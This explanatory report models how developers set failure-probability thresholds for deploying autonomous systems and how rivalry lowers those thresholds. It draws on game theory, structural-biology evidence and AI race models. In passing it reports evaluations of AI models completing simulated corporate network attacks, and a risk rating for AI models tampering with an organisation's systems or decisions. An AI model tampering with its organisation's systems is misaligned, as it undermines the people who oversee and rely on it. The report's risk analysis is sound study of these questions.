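# Rival developers with different reliability thresholds: how competition changes the decision to deploy imperfect autonomous systems

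## What is a reliability threshold, and why do developers set different ones?

A reliability threshold is the highest chance of failure at which a developer will deploy a system. Anyone who releases a system that acts on its own, such as a driverless car, an autonomous weapon or an AI agent with access to a company's computers, has such a threshold, written down or not, because no amount of testing brings the chance of failure to zero. Developers, armies and regulators set different thresholds. Developers also compete, so a less strict developer may deploy before a stricter one. Game theorists have studied how the stricter developer responds, and there are practical examples in weapons procurement, medicine regulation, driverless cars and, more recently, AI companies.

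Two developers with the same system and the same test results could both conclude that deploying it today carries a 3% chance of causing a serious accident. One might release it while the other continues testing for fourteen months. Both have read the data correctly, and both may be acting sensibly by their own standards.

Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos in 3 of 10. Anthropic let only about 40 organisations use its model, while OpenAI released its model to the public with strict guardrails and kept the less guarded versions for vetted defenders. The comparison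 is loose because these were two different models and the danger was misuse by people rather than malfunction. Guardrails also change what the public can get out of a model, so the risk after release may have differed more than the scores did.

The *failure probability*, written *p*, is the chance that the system, if deployed now, causes the harm in question. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) defines *deployment* as the act of releasing AI systems as standalone models, applications or services, and notes that developers often deploy their newest systems internally first, where outsiders see little. An army that fields a weapon also deploys it in this sense. The everyday word for the threshold is *the bar*. A high bar means accepting only a small *p*, so a developer that lowers its bar accepts a larger one. Of two rivals, this report calls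 the one with the higher bar the *cautious developer* and the other the *less cautious rival*, without implying praise or blame.

### A rule for a developer with no rival

The model that follows is an illustration built for this text, with round numbers that estimate nothing. Success is worth *v* to the developer, failure costs it *L*, and never deploying brings zero. The expected payoff from deploying now is

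$$(1-p)v - pL = v - p(v+L),$$

so deploying beats never deploying as long as

$$p \le \frac{v}{v+L}.$$

With $v=1$ and $L=9$ the cut-off is 10%.

Doctors have long used a rule of the same form to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of further testing by deriving two cut-offs for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower cut-off, treats above the upper one, and tests further in between.

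A developer has that middle course too. Suppose that testing and repair cut the failure probability at a steady rate *k*, so that $p(t)=p_0e^{-kt}$ after *t* years, and that the developer discounts whatever lies in the future at a rate *r*. Deploying at time *t* is then worth

$$U(t)=e^{-rt}\,[\,v-p(t)(v+L)\,].$$

To find the best date, differentiate:

$$U'(t)=e^{-rt}\,[\,(r+k)\,p(t)(v+L)-rv\,].$$

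The term with *p* in it is the gain from waiting a little longer, since the expected loss shrinks and recedes. The term *rv* is the cost, a prize that arrives later. While *p* is large the gain wins. As testing drives *p* down, the gain shrinks and the cost stays put, and the developer should deploy at the moment they are equal:

$$p^*=\frac{rv}{(r+k)(v+L)}=\frac{r}{r+k}\times\frac{v}{v+L}.$$

The *solo threshold*, $p^*$, is the threshold a developer would choose if it had no rival. A developer whose system is already below $p^*$ deploys at once.

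When $k=0.5$, a year of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk. If $r=0.1$ and $v=1$, the solo threshold is 1.67% for a developer with $L=9$ and 4.17% for one with $L=3$. A system with a 3% failure probability falls between the two, so in the example the developer with $L=3$ deploys and the one with $L=9$ keeps testing. If the choice were now or never, both would deploy, because their thresholds would be 10% and 25%. Most of their strictness comes from the option to wait, which divides each threshold by six with these numbers.

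The cautious developer gains only a little by waiting, though. Deploying at 3% would bring it 0.70, and waiting the 14 months brings 0.74. If both developers start from the same level of risk, above both thresholds, the less cautious one is ready 22 months sooner. If a rival's early release can reduce the prize, each developer's best release date depends on the other's. We then look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own.

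Software developers have long faced this trade-off. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) starts from Goel and Okumoto's standard model of how many faults testers will have found by a given date. Fixing a fault after release costs much more than fixing it during testing, but every extra day of testing costs money and delays the product. The best release date balances these costs. The best choice is to skip testing entirely when delay is ruinous, and not to use the program when faults after release cost far more than it is worth.

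### Five reasons inside the formula

Two developers can differ in any of the quantities that make up $p^*$. The table varies one quantity at a time and shows the wait before deployment for a system that starts with a failure probability of 5%.

| Case | Solo threshold | Wait from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: *v* = 1, *L* = 9, *r* = 0.1, *k* = 0.5 | 1.67% | 2.2 years |
| Failure costs the developer less: *L* = 3 | 4.17% | 4 months |
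| Bigger prize: *v* = 2 | 3.03% | 1 year |
| More impatience: *r* = 0.3 | 3.75% | 7 months |
| Faster testing: *k* = 1 | 0.91% | 1.7 years |
| Slower testing: *k* = 0.1 | 5.00% | none |

A developer's threshold depends heavily on how much of the harm it bears, because *L* counts only the developer's own share of the damage. If an accident does damage of 9 and the developer bears a third of it, then $L=3$, and the accident risk it will accept rises from 1.67% to 4.17%, although the accident is as bad as before. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) polled 272 experts, who put 18 of 24 AI risks at more than a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. The study calls for regulation, liability and compulsory insurance to make developers carry "costs currently borne by the public". Ordinary selfishness can also make a developer accept more risk. In *A simple model of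 AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

Liability law can put some of the missing harm back into *L*, but only as much as the company can pay. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are less than the damage it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) stresses that this happens to large firms as well as to individuals, and cites strong evidence from environmental liabilities that it weakens care. Suppose the damage is 99 and the company could pay 9. If the company were responsible for all the damage, its bar would be 0.17%. Its own bar is 1.67%, ten times as permissive, and would stay there if the possible damage doubled. Two firms facing the same law can therefore set different bars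 because one is richer.

A larger prize *v* has the opposite effect. A start-up that will close without a launch gains more from success than a conglomerate with a dozen other products, and an army losing a war gains more than one at peace. Doubling the prize in the table moves the bar from 1.67% to 3.03%.

Impatience lowers the reliability threshold in this model, which gives no value to the time before deployment. It can have the opposite effect when the developer already has something to lose. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2026), includes the value of people's existing lives. It considers when humanity should launch an AI far more capable than people, given that a good outcome might extend lives by centuries and a bad one would end them. If longer life is the only gain, people who discount the future prefer a later launch, because the lives they might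 lose are near and the extra centuries are far off. If life after the launch would also be much better than life now, discounting favors an earlier launch.

The speed of testing has the least obvious effect. Faster learning makes the threshold stricter, because each month of waiting reduces the risk more, but it can also shorten the wait, because the system reaches that threshold sooner. Very slow learning shortens the wait too, because waiting achieves so little. At $k=0.1$, a developer with a 5% risk deploys immediately. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own model, with the longest delays at intermediate-to-slow rates. He adds that it is best never to launch if the initial risk is extremely high and developers learn almost nothing from testing.

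Treating *k* as constant is a simplification. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar one, in which every month of safety learning multiplies the remaining hazard by the same factor. Without learning, an extra month only adds exposure to the hazards already present. But *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) allows safety knowledge to lose value as capability advances, so lessons from today's model protect less well against the next. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system to study, followed by a slowdown. If *k* drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the solo threshold rises from 1.67% to 5%, and a developer that has been holding back a system with a 3% risk will release it as soon as it stops learning much from tests. To outsiders this would look like a loss of nerve or principle, even though the developer's values have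 not changed.

Developers also have some influence over the starting risk and *k*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's probability of disaster is not fixed, and that careful training, inspection and safeguards can make the risks very small, though never zero.

### Different estimates and different yardsticks

Two developers with the same reliability threshold can still decide differently if they disagree about *p*. Estimating the probability of disaster from test results takes judgment, especially for events that have never happened. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses as a comparison, 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The self-selected audience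 at a Harvard event averaged about 50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives estimates from well-known figures ranging from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), though it takes them from secondary lists and the people on them did not all mean the same thing by "doom". These estimates concern AI as a whole rather than one system on one date, so none of them is a *p* in the sense used here, but they suggest how far apart informed people can be when they read the same evidence.

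An outsider who sees only the release cannot tell whether the developer set a low reliability threshold or made an optimistic estimate of the system's reliability, which is a practical problem for regulators. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show that a tax on expected social harm, the textbook remedy for harm to others, does not produce the best outcome when developers hold different beliefs about risk and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a trial in a restricted setting, then use the results of the trial to approve or withdraw the system.

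Developers may also measure reliability against different standards. Some industries use an absolute limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Other standards are relative. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, while AI companies variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. A machine that fails half as often as a person meets the human standard but may still fail a thousand times more often than an absolute limit allows. Relative standards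 can also allow total risk to rise without any developer breaching them, if each asks only whether its model adds much to the risk from models already on the market.

It is often hard to tell what reliability threshold an AI company uses. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observed that companies defined what was too risky to release by a model's capabilities, without stating a probability of harm, and Ziosi and colleagues found that this practice was still dominant two years later. When companies do give numbers, they tend to be measures of the model's behaviour. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the criteria of Elon Musk's company xAI, which would deploy a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions and was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. The criteria don't state how much harm either rate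 would lead to.

Anthropic expresses risk in words such as "low" and "very unlikely", which appear in the headings of its *Risk Report* (2026). In August 2026, its risk rating for models that tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions rose from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). These ratings show that the estimate went up, but not by how much, or how far it now is from the level at which Anthropic would stop. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that no one has published a universally accepted set of thresholds, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) acknowledges that structured safety arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

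### Delay has victims too

A lower limit on acceptable risk is not always better, because a system that would have prevented deaths prevents none while it is still being tested. Bostrom gives an extreme example. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that a successful superintelligence might cure. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching at once would increase the average person's expected lifespan as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. The simple rule above gives the same figure, since the gain *v* is 1,360 years, the loss *L* is 40, and $v/(v+L)$ is 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

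The 97% figure depends heavily on what is counted. The calculation includes only people now alive, so *L* leaves out the loss of all future generations. It also treats a life of 1,400 years as worth exactly 35 times a life of 40, but most people would refuse a gamble on those terms if it meant they would probably die next week. When Bostrom relaxes this second assumption and adds the option to wait, short delays are often best. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is one of the existing people on whose behalf Bostrom argues, and at 58 he fears that the race towards superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65.

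The argument also holds at lower stakes. Suppose a system would bring society a benefit of 10 and a failure would cause harm of 90. The solo threshold is 1.67% when all benefits and harms are counted. A developer that earns only 1 of the 10 but has to pay for all 90 sets its threshold at 0.18% and deploys more than four years later than would be best for society. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, conclude that the law should shield developers from liability where an activity brings large benefits to others, to avoid discouraging it. Where those benefits are small, they conclude that liability is a useful check on excessive experimentation.

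## When does a less cautious rival make a developer lower its bar?

A less cautious rival makes a developer lower its bar when the developer would lose a lot by coming second. If it would lose little, or even gain, it can keep its bar where it is or raise it. The *second-place value*, written *W*, is what a developer still expects to gain after a rival has deployed first. Economists call it *preemption* when a developer deploys earlier than it would alone to keep a rival from deploying first.

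### Adding a rival to the model

The cautious developer with $v=1$, $L=9$, $r=0.1$ and $k=0.5$ has a solo threshold of 1.67%. Suppose a rival is working on a similar system and deploys at a constant rate of *h* per year, so the probability that it has not yet deployed after *t* years is $e^{-ht}$. With $h=0.4$, the rival has a 33% chance of deploying within a year and takes two and a half years on average to deploy. If the rival goes first, the developer receives *W* at that moment and loses its chance at the first-place prize.

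A plan to deploy at time *T* is then worth

$$U(T)=e^{-(r+h)T}\,[\,v-p(T)(v+L)\,]+\int_0^T h\,e^{-(r+h)t}\,W\,dt.$$

The first term is the payoff from deploying first, discounted for time and for the chance that the rival gets there earlier. The integral adds up the second-place value over all the dates on which that might happen. Differentiating gives

$$U'(T)=e^{-(r+h)T}\,[\,(r+h+k)\,p(T)(v+L)-(r+h)v+hW\,].$$

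Waiting pays while the bracket is positive. Testing drives *p* down until the bracket reaches zero, and at that point the developer should deploy:

$$p^*=\frac{(r+h)v-hW}{(r+h+k)(v+L)}.$$

Setting $h=0$ gives the solo threshold. The table assumes $h=0.4$ and an initial failure probability of 20%. A larger percentage in the table means a lower bar.

| Case | Reliability threshold | Wait from 20% | Chance of deploying first |
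|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 1.67% | 5.0 years | n/a |
| *W* = 0 | 5.00% | 2.8 years | 33% |
| *W* = 0.5 | 3.00% | 3.8 years | 22% |
| *W* = 0.9 | 1.40% | 5.3 years | 12% |

When the second developer to deploy gets nothing, *h* enters the formula exactly where *r* did, so the developer behaves like one with no rival and a discount rate of 50% a year instead of 10%. If it kept its bar at 1.67%, it would deploy first only 14% of the time and its expected payoff would be 0.07. Lowering the bar to 5% raises the payoff to 0.125, which is still far below the 0.51 it could expect with no rival.

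With $W=0.9$, having a rival raises the developer's expected payoff to 0.73, because the developer will probably receive 0.9 when the rival deploys instead of testing for five years to earn 0.83. If $W$ were above 1.25, the developer would never want to deploy first.

The system with a 3% failure probability shows both effects. Without a rival, this developer would test it for another 14 months. With a rival, the developer releases it immediately if $W=0$ and tests it for 18 months if $W=0.9$.

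### Where the direction changes

Write $p_s$ for the solo threshold. The formula for $p^*$ can then be rearranged as a weighted average:

$$p^*=\frac{(r+k)\,p_s+h\,\dfrac{v-W}{v+L}}{(r+k)+h}.$$

The fraction $(v-W)/(v+L)$ is the failure probability at which deploying now is worth exactly *W*. A faster rival gives that fraction more weight and so pulls the threshold towards it. The developer therefore lowers its bar if the fraction is larger than $p_s$, which is the same as saying

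$$W<v-p_s(v+L)=\frac{k}{r+k}\,v.$$

If the two sides are equal, the developer's bar doesn't change, and if $W$ is larger, the developer raises it. In the example, the two sides are equal at $W=0.83$.

The right-hand side is the payoff from deploying at the solo threshold. A developer that has no rival and has just reached that threshold is indifferent between deploying today and deploying slightly later. With a rival, a developer that waits might get *W* instead of the 0.83 it could have had today. If *W* is also 0.83, the developer loses nothing and has no reason to change its plan, which is why this payoff is the cutoff.

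The dividing line doesn't depend on how soon the rival may deploy (*h*) or on the loss from a failure (*L*). Changing *h* affects how far the bar moves but not which way, while a larger *L* affects where the bar starts but doesn't prevent competition from lowering it. The line does depend on the speed of testing (*k*). It is at 0.5 when $k=0.1$ and at 0.91 when $k=1$, so a developer that learns quickly is more likely to lower its bar in response to a rival. Such a developer would have deployed a very safe system if left alone, so it has more to lose by coming second.

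As *h* grows very large, the weight on the solo threshold approaches zero and the developer deploys as soon as going first is worth *W*. With $W=0$, its bar approaches 10%, the cut-off for a now-or-never decision, where the expected payoff is zero. Competition has then eliminated the whole advantage of going first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) reach a similar result in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, a classic paper in which two firms each choose when to adopt a technology. They show that the threat of preemption makes the first and second adopters earn the same, but that this need not hold with more than two firms.

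In their model, both firms can also wait and adopt late if preempting brings only a small gain, since neither has a reason to move early. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites the economist Weeds, who found that two firms may both delay a risky investment when uncertainty is great enough, and likened them to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint.

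### What second place is worth

Giving the runner-up a fair share of the market is not enough to make a developer raise its bar before the rival launches. Suppose the rival's launch simply halves the prize. The developer then faces the one-developer problem again with $v=0.5$, which gives a second-place value of about 0.31 at the relevant moment. Before the launch, its bar is 3.75%, less than half as strict as its solo bar. After the launch, its bar is 0.88%, which is stricter than its solo bar because the race is over and the smaller prize justifies less risk.

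Even if the rival took no customers, its launch would only leave the developer where it would have been alone. The developer can't do better there than its own best plan, so *W* could not rise above the dividing line while the developer was still testing towards its solo threshold. A rival can therefore raise the developer's bar only if its launch helps the developer in some way.

The most obvious way a rival can help a developer is by providing information. When the rival's system fails in public, the developer can find out why and check its own. Suppose that a rival's launch teaches the developer enough to halve its remaining failure probability and takes no customers. The developer's bar then rises from a failure probability of 1.67% to 1.25%, because it benefits from letting the rival go first. But if the launch also takes a tenth of the prize, the bar is 1.75%, slightly lower than if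 the developer were alone, so the lost business more than cancels the effect of the information.

Secrecy can make competitors more careful. *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, studies two players who each gather evidence about the same risky project and compete to invest first. When the evidence is private, a player who is about to go first has to consider that the other may have held back because of bad news. Players therefore want more evidence before they act, and invest later than they would if findings were public.

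Customers can also make it valuable to launch second. Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late than Early*, model two firms that can market a new product at any time while its quality keeps improving. The early firm has the market to itself until the other arrives with something better. If going first becomes more profitable than going second before the first entrant's ideal launch date, the firms race and the first product comes out early. If going second is still more profitable on that date, neither firm tries to preempt the other. One launches the cruder product then, and the other keeps improving its own and earns more.

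In Dutta and colleagues' worked example, the outcome depends on how much customers differ. Buyers who care a lot about quality pay for the later product and the rest buy the early one, so the firms don't have to compete for the same customers and both can charge more. When customers are too alike, the firms race to release first. Dutta and colleagues say a race can also occur when early entrants lock customers in, or when imitation is too slow for the second firm to catch up usefully.

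Quality in their model means whatever customers will pay for, which may not include reliability. A safer product earns its maker nothing extra if buyers can't tell that it fails less often, don't care about the difference, or aren't the ones harmed by the failures.

Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube (2005), in *Innovation timing games*, also find that competition can turn into a waiting game in which the second mover does better. This happens with process innovation (a better way of making an existing product) at any research cost, and with new products when research costs are high.

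At the other extreme, the winner takes everything. Tan assumes that the second developer of artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do all human cognitive tasks, would get approximately nothing, because the first would gain overwhelming economic and military power. With $W=0$, a developer lowers its bar whatever the other numbers are, as long as testing still reduces the risk. Tan therefore suggests sharing the prize, for instance through windfall clauses, which are commitments to give away part of any exceptionally large profit. In the two-developer model, such an agreement raises $W$ and lowers the payoff from winning. But the result depends on the strong assumption that second place is worthless. A developer that expects several companies to keep selling similar systems for years has much less reason to hurry.

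### When each side reacts to the other

So far only the cautious developer has responded. Its less cautious rival, with $L=3$, has a solo threshold of 4.17%. If the rival faces the same $h=0.4$ and also gets nothing for second place, its threshold rises to 12.5%. Starting from a 20% failure probability, it would deploy after 11 months instead of a little over three years.

This worsens the cautious developer's position, since its rival is now likely to deploy sooner. If *h* doubles to 0.8, the cautious developer relaxes its bar again, from 5% to 6.4%. If *h* also doubles for the rival, the rival relaxes its own bar to 16.1%. Each developer has more reason to hurry when the other does, but neither will go past its now-or-never cut-off, which is 10% for the cautious developer and 25% for its rival.

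Economists call decisions like these *strategic complements* because more of an action by one side makes the other want more of it, and *strategic substitutes* when it makes the other want less. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer introduced both terms in *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985). The same two developers can be in either situation, depending on *W*. If second place is worth 0.9 to both, the less cautious developer's bar tightens from 4.17% to 3.5% and the cautious developer's from 1.67% to 1.4%. Both then take longer to deploy, so *h* falls and each bar moves back towards its solo level. This kind of competition tends to stabilise, whereas with a low *W*, each developer's lower bar leads the other to lower its own further.

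Second place may also be worth more to one developer than to the other. A company with a reputation for safety might keep 0.9 if it came second, while an unknown start-up would keep nothing. The trusted company would then set its bar at 1.4% and the start-up at 12.5%. Competition moves their bars apart, much as it separates the firms in the model by Dutta and colleagues, where one releases a crude product early and the other a refined product late.

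The least realistic assumption in this model is that *h* is constant. A rival that is testing to meet its own bar is unlikely to deploy at first and becomes more likely to over time. The developer's bar depends on how likely the rival is to deploy soon, so news of an imminent launch can shift that bar abruptly. If *h* went from 0.4 to 5 and stayed there, a developer with $W=0$ would move its bar from 5% to 9.1%. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, study a research race in which results arrive with a delay. Investment declines, stops and then starts again, so the threat from a rival can fall and later return.

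Developers often can't see how far along their rivals are. Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017), in *Researcher's Dilemma*, model researchers who have breakthroughs in private and must decide how long to let an idea mature before they publish it. They find that skill at discovering ideas and skill at developing them have contrasting effects on the quality of the published work. In a discussion-paper version, they add that a race harms quality less when extra time adds more value to the work.

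The two-developer model also leaves out failures that harm both developers. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that such failures can lead rivals to slow down together.

### A test on protein structures

The effect of competition on reliability thresholds is hard to measure, because developers release few systems and nobody scores them all on the same scale. Competition's effect on quality is easier to measure in structural biology. Scientists in this field work out a protein's three-dimensional shape by growing crystals of it, firing X-rays at them and fitting a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Taking more time over the crystals and the model usually gives a better structure. They deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which calculates or checks several measures of each structure's precision and fit, so they can't exaggerate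 the quality of their work.

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive to test whether competition makes scientists finish sooner and do worse work. They assume the runner-up never gets more credit than the winner, so in their model a race shortens the work. The effect is larger when credit is split very unequally, when a rival is likely to exist, and when the teams start at about the same time. Their main sample contains 20,434 proteins whose structures no one had deposited before.

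Hill and Stein counted a protein as part of a race if a second team had already deposited a nearly identical structure when the first team's became public. This shows which races took place, but a scientist's decision depends on the threat of a race, which may never happen. They therefore also estimated how promising each protein had looked in advance, by predicting how often other scientists would cite the structure based on the protein's organism, gene, type and the number of earlier papers about it. More promising proteins should attract more rivals.

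Proteins near the top of this ranking (90th percentile) were about 60% more likely to be part of a race than those near the bottom (10th percentile), although races were uncommon in both groups. Scientists completed the promising structures two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The archive records only the time between collecting the X-ray data and depositing the structure, so the measure of speed excludes the months that scientists spend growing crystals.

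The quality gap might arise because promising proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced it by only about 10%. A more convincing check compares two groups of scientists. Most structures come from university and company laboratories, where careers depend on being first to publish. About a fifth of the sample came from structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded consortia that aim to map the range of protein shapes. These groups had less reason to worry about being first, and published a paper on 19% of their structures, against 83% for the other laboratories.

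The university and company laboratories did the rushing. Their work was about as good as the consortia's on unpromising proteins but clearly worse on promising ones. They also spent less time on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, while the consortia spent slightly more. Using the consortia as a baseline, Hill and Stein estimate that competition led scientists to finish promising structures more than four months faster and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations. They consider this a cautious estimate because the consortia may have felt some competition too.

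Directly comparing structures that were part of a race with those that weren't gives weaker support. The raced structures took about five months less, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein attribute this to the difference between the races that happened and the threats that scientists perceived. They therefore also compared human proteins with those of other species, because human proteins attract more competition and are, if anything, slightly simpler. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the estimates imply that this extra competition shortened the work by two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. That conclusion depends on the assumption that human proteins would differ in quality only because of competition, which no one can fully verify.

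In another experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and told the rest that probably nobody was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group also planned slightly less checking, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six kinds of checks. Among more than 8,000 researchers in this and other fields, the threat of a rival shortened the planned work in every field and reduced planned checking in nearly all of them. These answers describe imaginary projects and come from the minority who responded to the survey, but random assignment means that differences between the projects can't explain the results.

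Together the results are good evidence that competition can lower the standard at which people release their work. They are weaker evidence of how far a developer of dangerous systems would lower its standard. A scientist who deposits an imprecise protein structure usually loses little by it, and the structure's quality is a matter of degree rather than a chance of causing an accident.

A race can evidently affect quality even when the loser keeps most of the reward. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams whose rivals published first received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to appear in top journals. If citations were all that mattered, second place would be worth about four-fifths of first place. In the two-developer model with $r=0.1$ and $k=0.5$, a developer would still lower its bar slightly under those rewards, though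 these values are not estimates for biology.

An early release is not always a loss to society. Hill and Stein give the example of an ornithologist who surveyed egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird. Had he published after 350 species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work. A poor protein structure is harder to improve, because the next team usually has to start again with new crystals. Later deposits closed about three-quarters of the quality gap, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. They do not conclude that science needs less competition overall, since competition also encourages effort.

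Some journals have tried to make second place more valuable by promising to treat a paper the same whether or not a rival has just published a similar one. Structural biologists once had a custom that dealt with the problem more directly. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others left that protein alone, so the team could take its time over the rest of the work. As the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, the custom became too hard to enforce, and structural biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on.

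## Who cuts corners, the leader or the one behind?

Either may cut corners, depending on how far apart they are. In the main models of risky technology races, a leader takes more risk when a rival is close behind and can be careful when its lead is large. A developer that is behind takes more risk when it dreads losing and still has a real chance of winning. If it has almost no chance, it has little to gain from hurrying. The two-developer model above omits these effects because it assumes the rival deploys at a constant rate, regardless of either side's progress.

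### A leader with a rival close behind

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is $c-s$, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score deploys first. That team's system works with probability *s* and fails with probability $p=1-s$, causing a *shared disaster*, which harms every team.

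A team that wins and succeeds gets 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1-e$, where *e* is *enmity*, or how bad the team finds the rival's win compared with a shared disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team finds a rival's victory 40% as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below $s-\Delta$. Overtaking is then worth almost $s-\Delta$ to the second team, and staying behind is worth $(1-e)s$. The second team stays behind as long as

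$$s-\Delta \le (1-e)s, \quad\text{or}\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e* without losing its place, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. The second team is more reckless, with a safety level of 0.2 in this equilibrium, but it never deploys, so all the danger comes from the leader.

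Sharing the prize makes the leader safer. Bova and colleagues add a windfall clause to the model. Suppose the winner gives half its prize to good causes, and the teams find those donations only 20% as bad as a disaster. By their formula, this cuts the effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.28. The same lead of 0.2 now allows a safety level of 0.72, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. Although the leader gives away half its prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because it is much more likely to get one. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and they all have to trust the winner to pay.

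Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know. The table applies their formulas with an enmity of 0.5. When *μ* is large, teams differ more in capability, so they gain less by cutting safety.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| *μ* = 1, each team knows only its own | 56% | 72% |
| *μ* = 1, everyone knows all capabilities | 42% | 67% |
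| *μ* = 5, nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| *μ* = 5, each team knows only its own | 3% | 1% |
| *μ* = 5, everyone knows all capabilities | 10% | 22% |

In every case, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risk, so the winner is dangerous only if all the teams are weak. That is unlikely when capabilities vary widely, and even less likely with five teams than with two, which is why adding teams lowers the risk in that row. When teams know all the capabilities, a strong leader also takes risks if the second team is close behind. The discussion of verification below covers whether developers should disclose their capabilities.

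### A laggard that still has a chance

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that everyone knows is behind never deploys first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper about races between states, gives the player that is behind, the *laggard*, a real chance of winning.

Two players each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period each has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A player can wait or deploy any version of the technology up to its own level. More capable versions are more likely to win the race, but *full deployment*, which means deploying the most capable version a player can build, carries a disaster risk of $\delta_0$. A player at level 2 can instead deploy the level-1 version, which it understands better, at a smaller risk of $\delta_1$. At level 3 the technology is safe and always works.

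Both players get −1 if there is a disaster. If one player wins without a disaster, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*. The enmity *e* is always below 1, so each player would rather lose than suffer a disaster. If a deployment achieves nothing, the race goes on.

A simplified calculation shows when a player will gamble. Suppose it will lose with probability *ℓ* if it waits, so that waiting is worth $-\ell e$. If it deploys now, it causes a disaster with probability δ, achieves nothing with probability σ, and otherwise wins. Deploying is then worth $-\delta-\sigma\ell e$, which is better than waiting if

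$$\ell\, e\,(1-\sigma) > \delta.$$

Suppose a laggard has an 80% chance of losing if it waits. If it deploys, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of changing nothing. It deploys if *e*, which measures how bad losing is relative to a disaster, is above 0.5. If its technology were much weaker, with a 5% chance of winning and the same 20% chance of disaster, it would deploy only if *e* were above 1. The model rules that out, so the laggard would wait however much it hated losing. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might.

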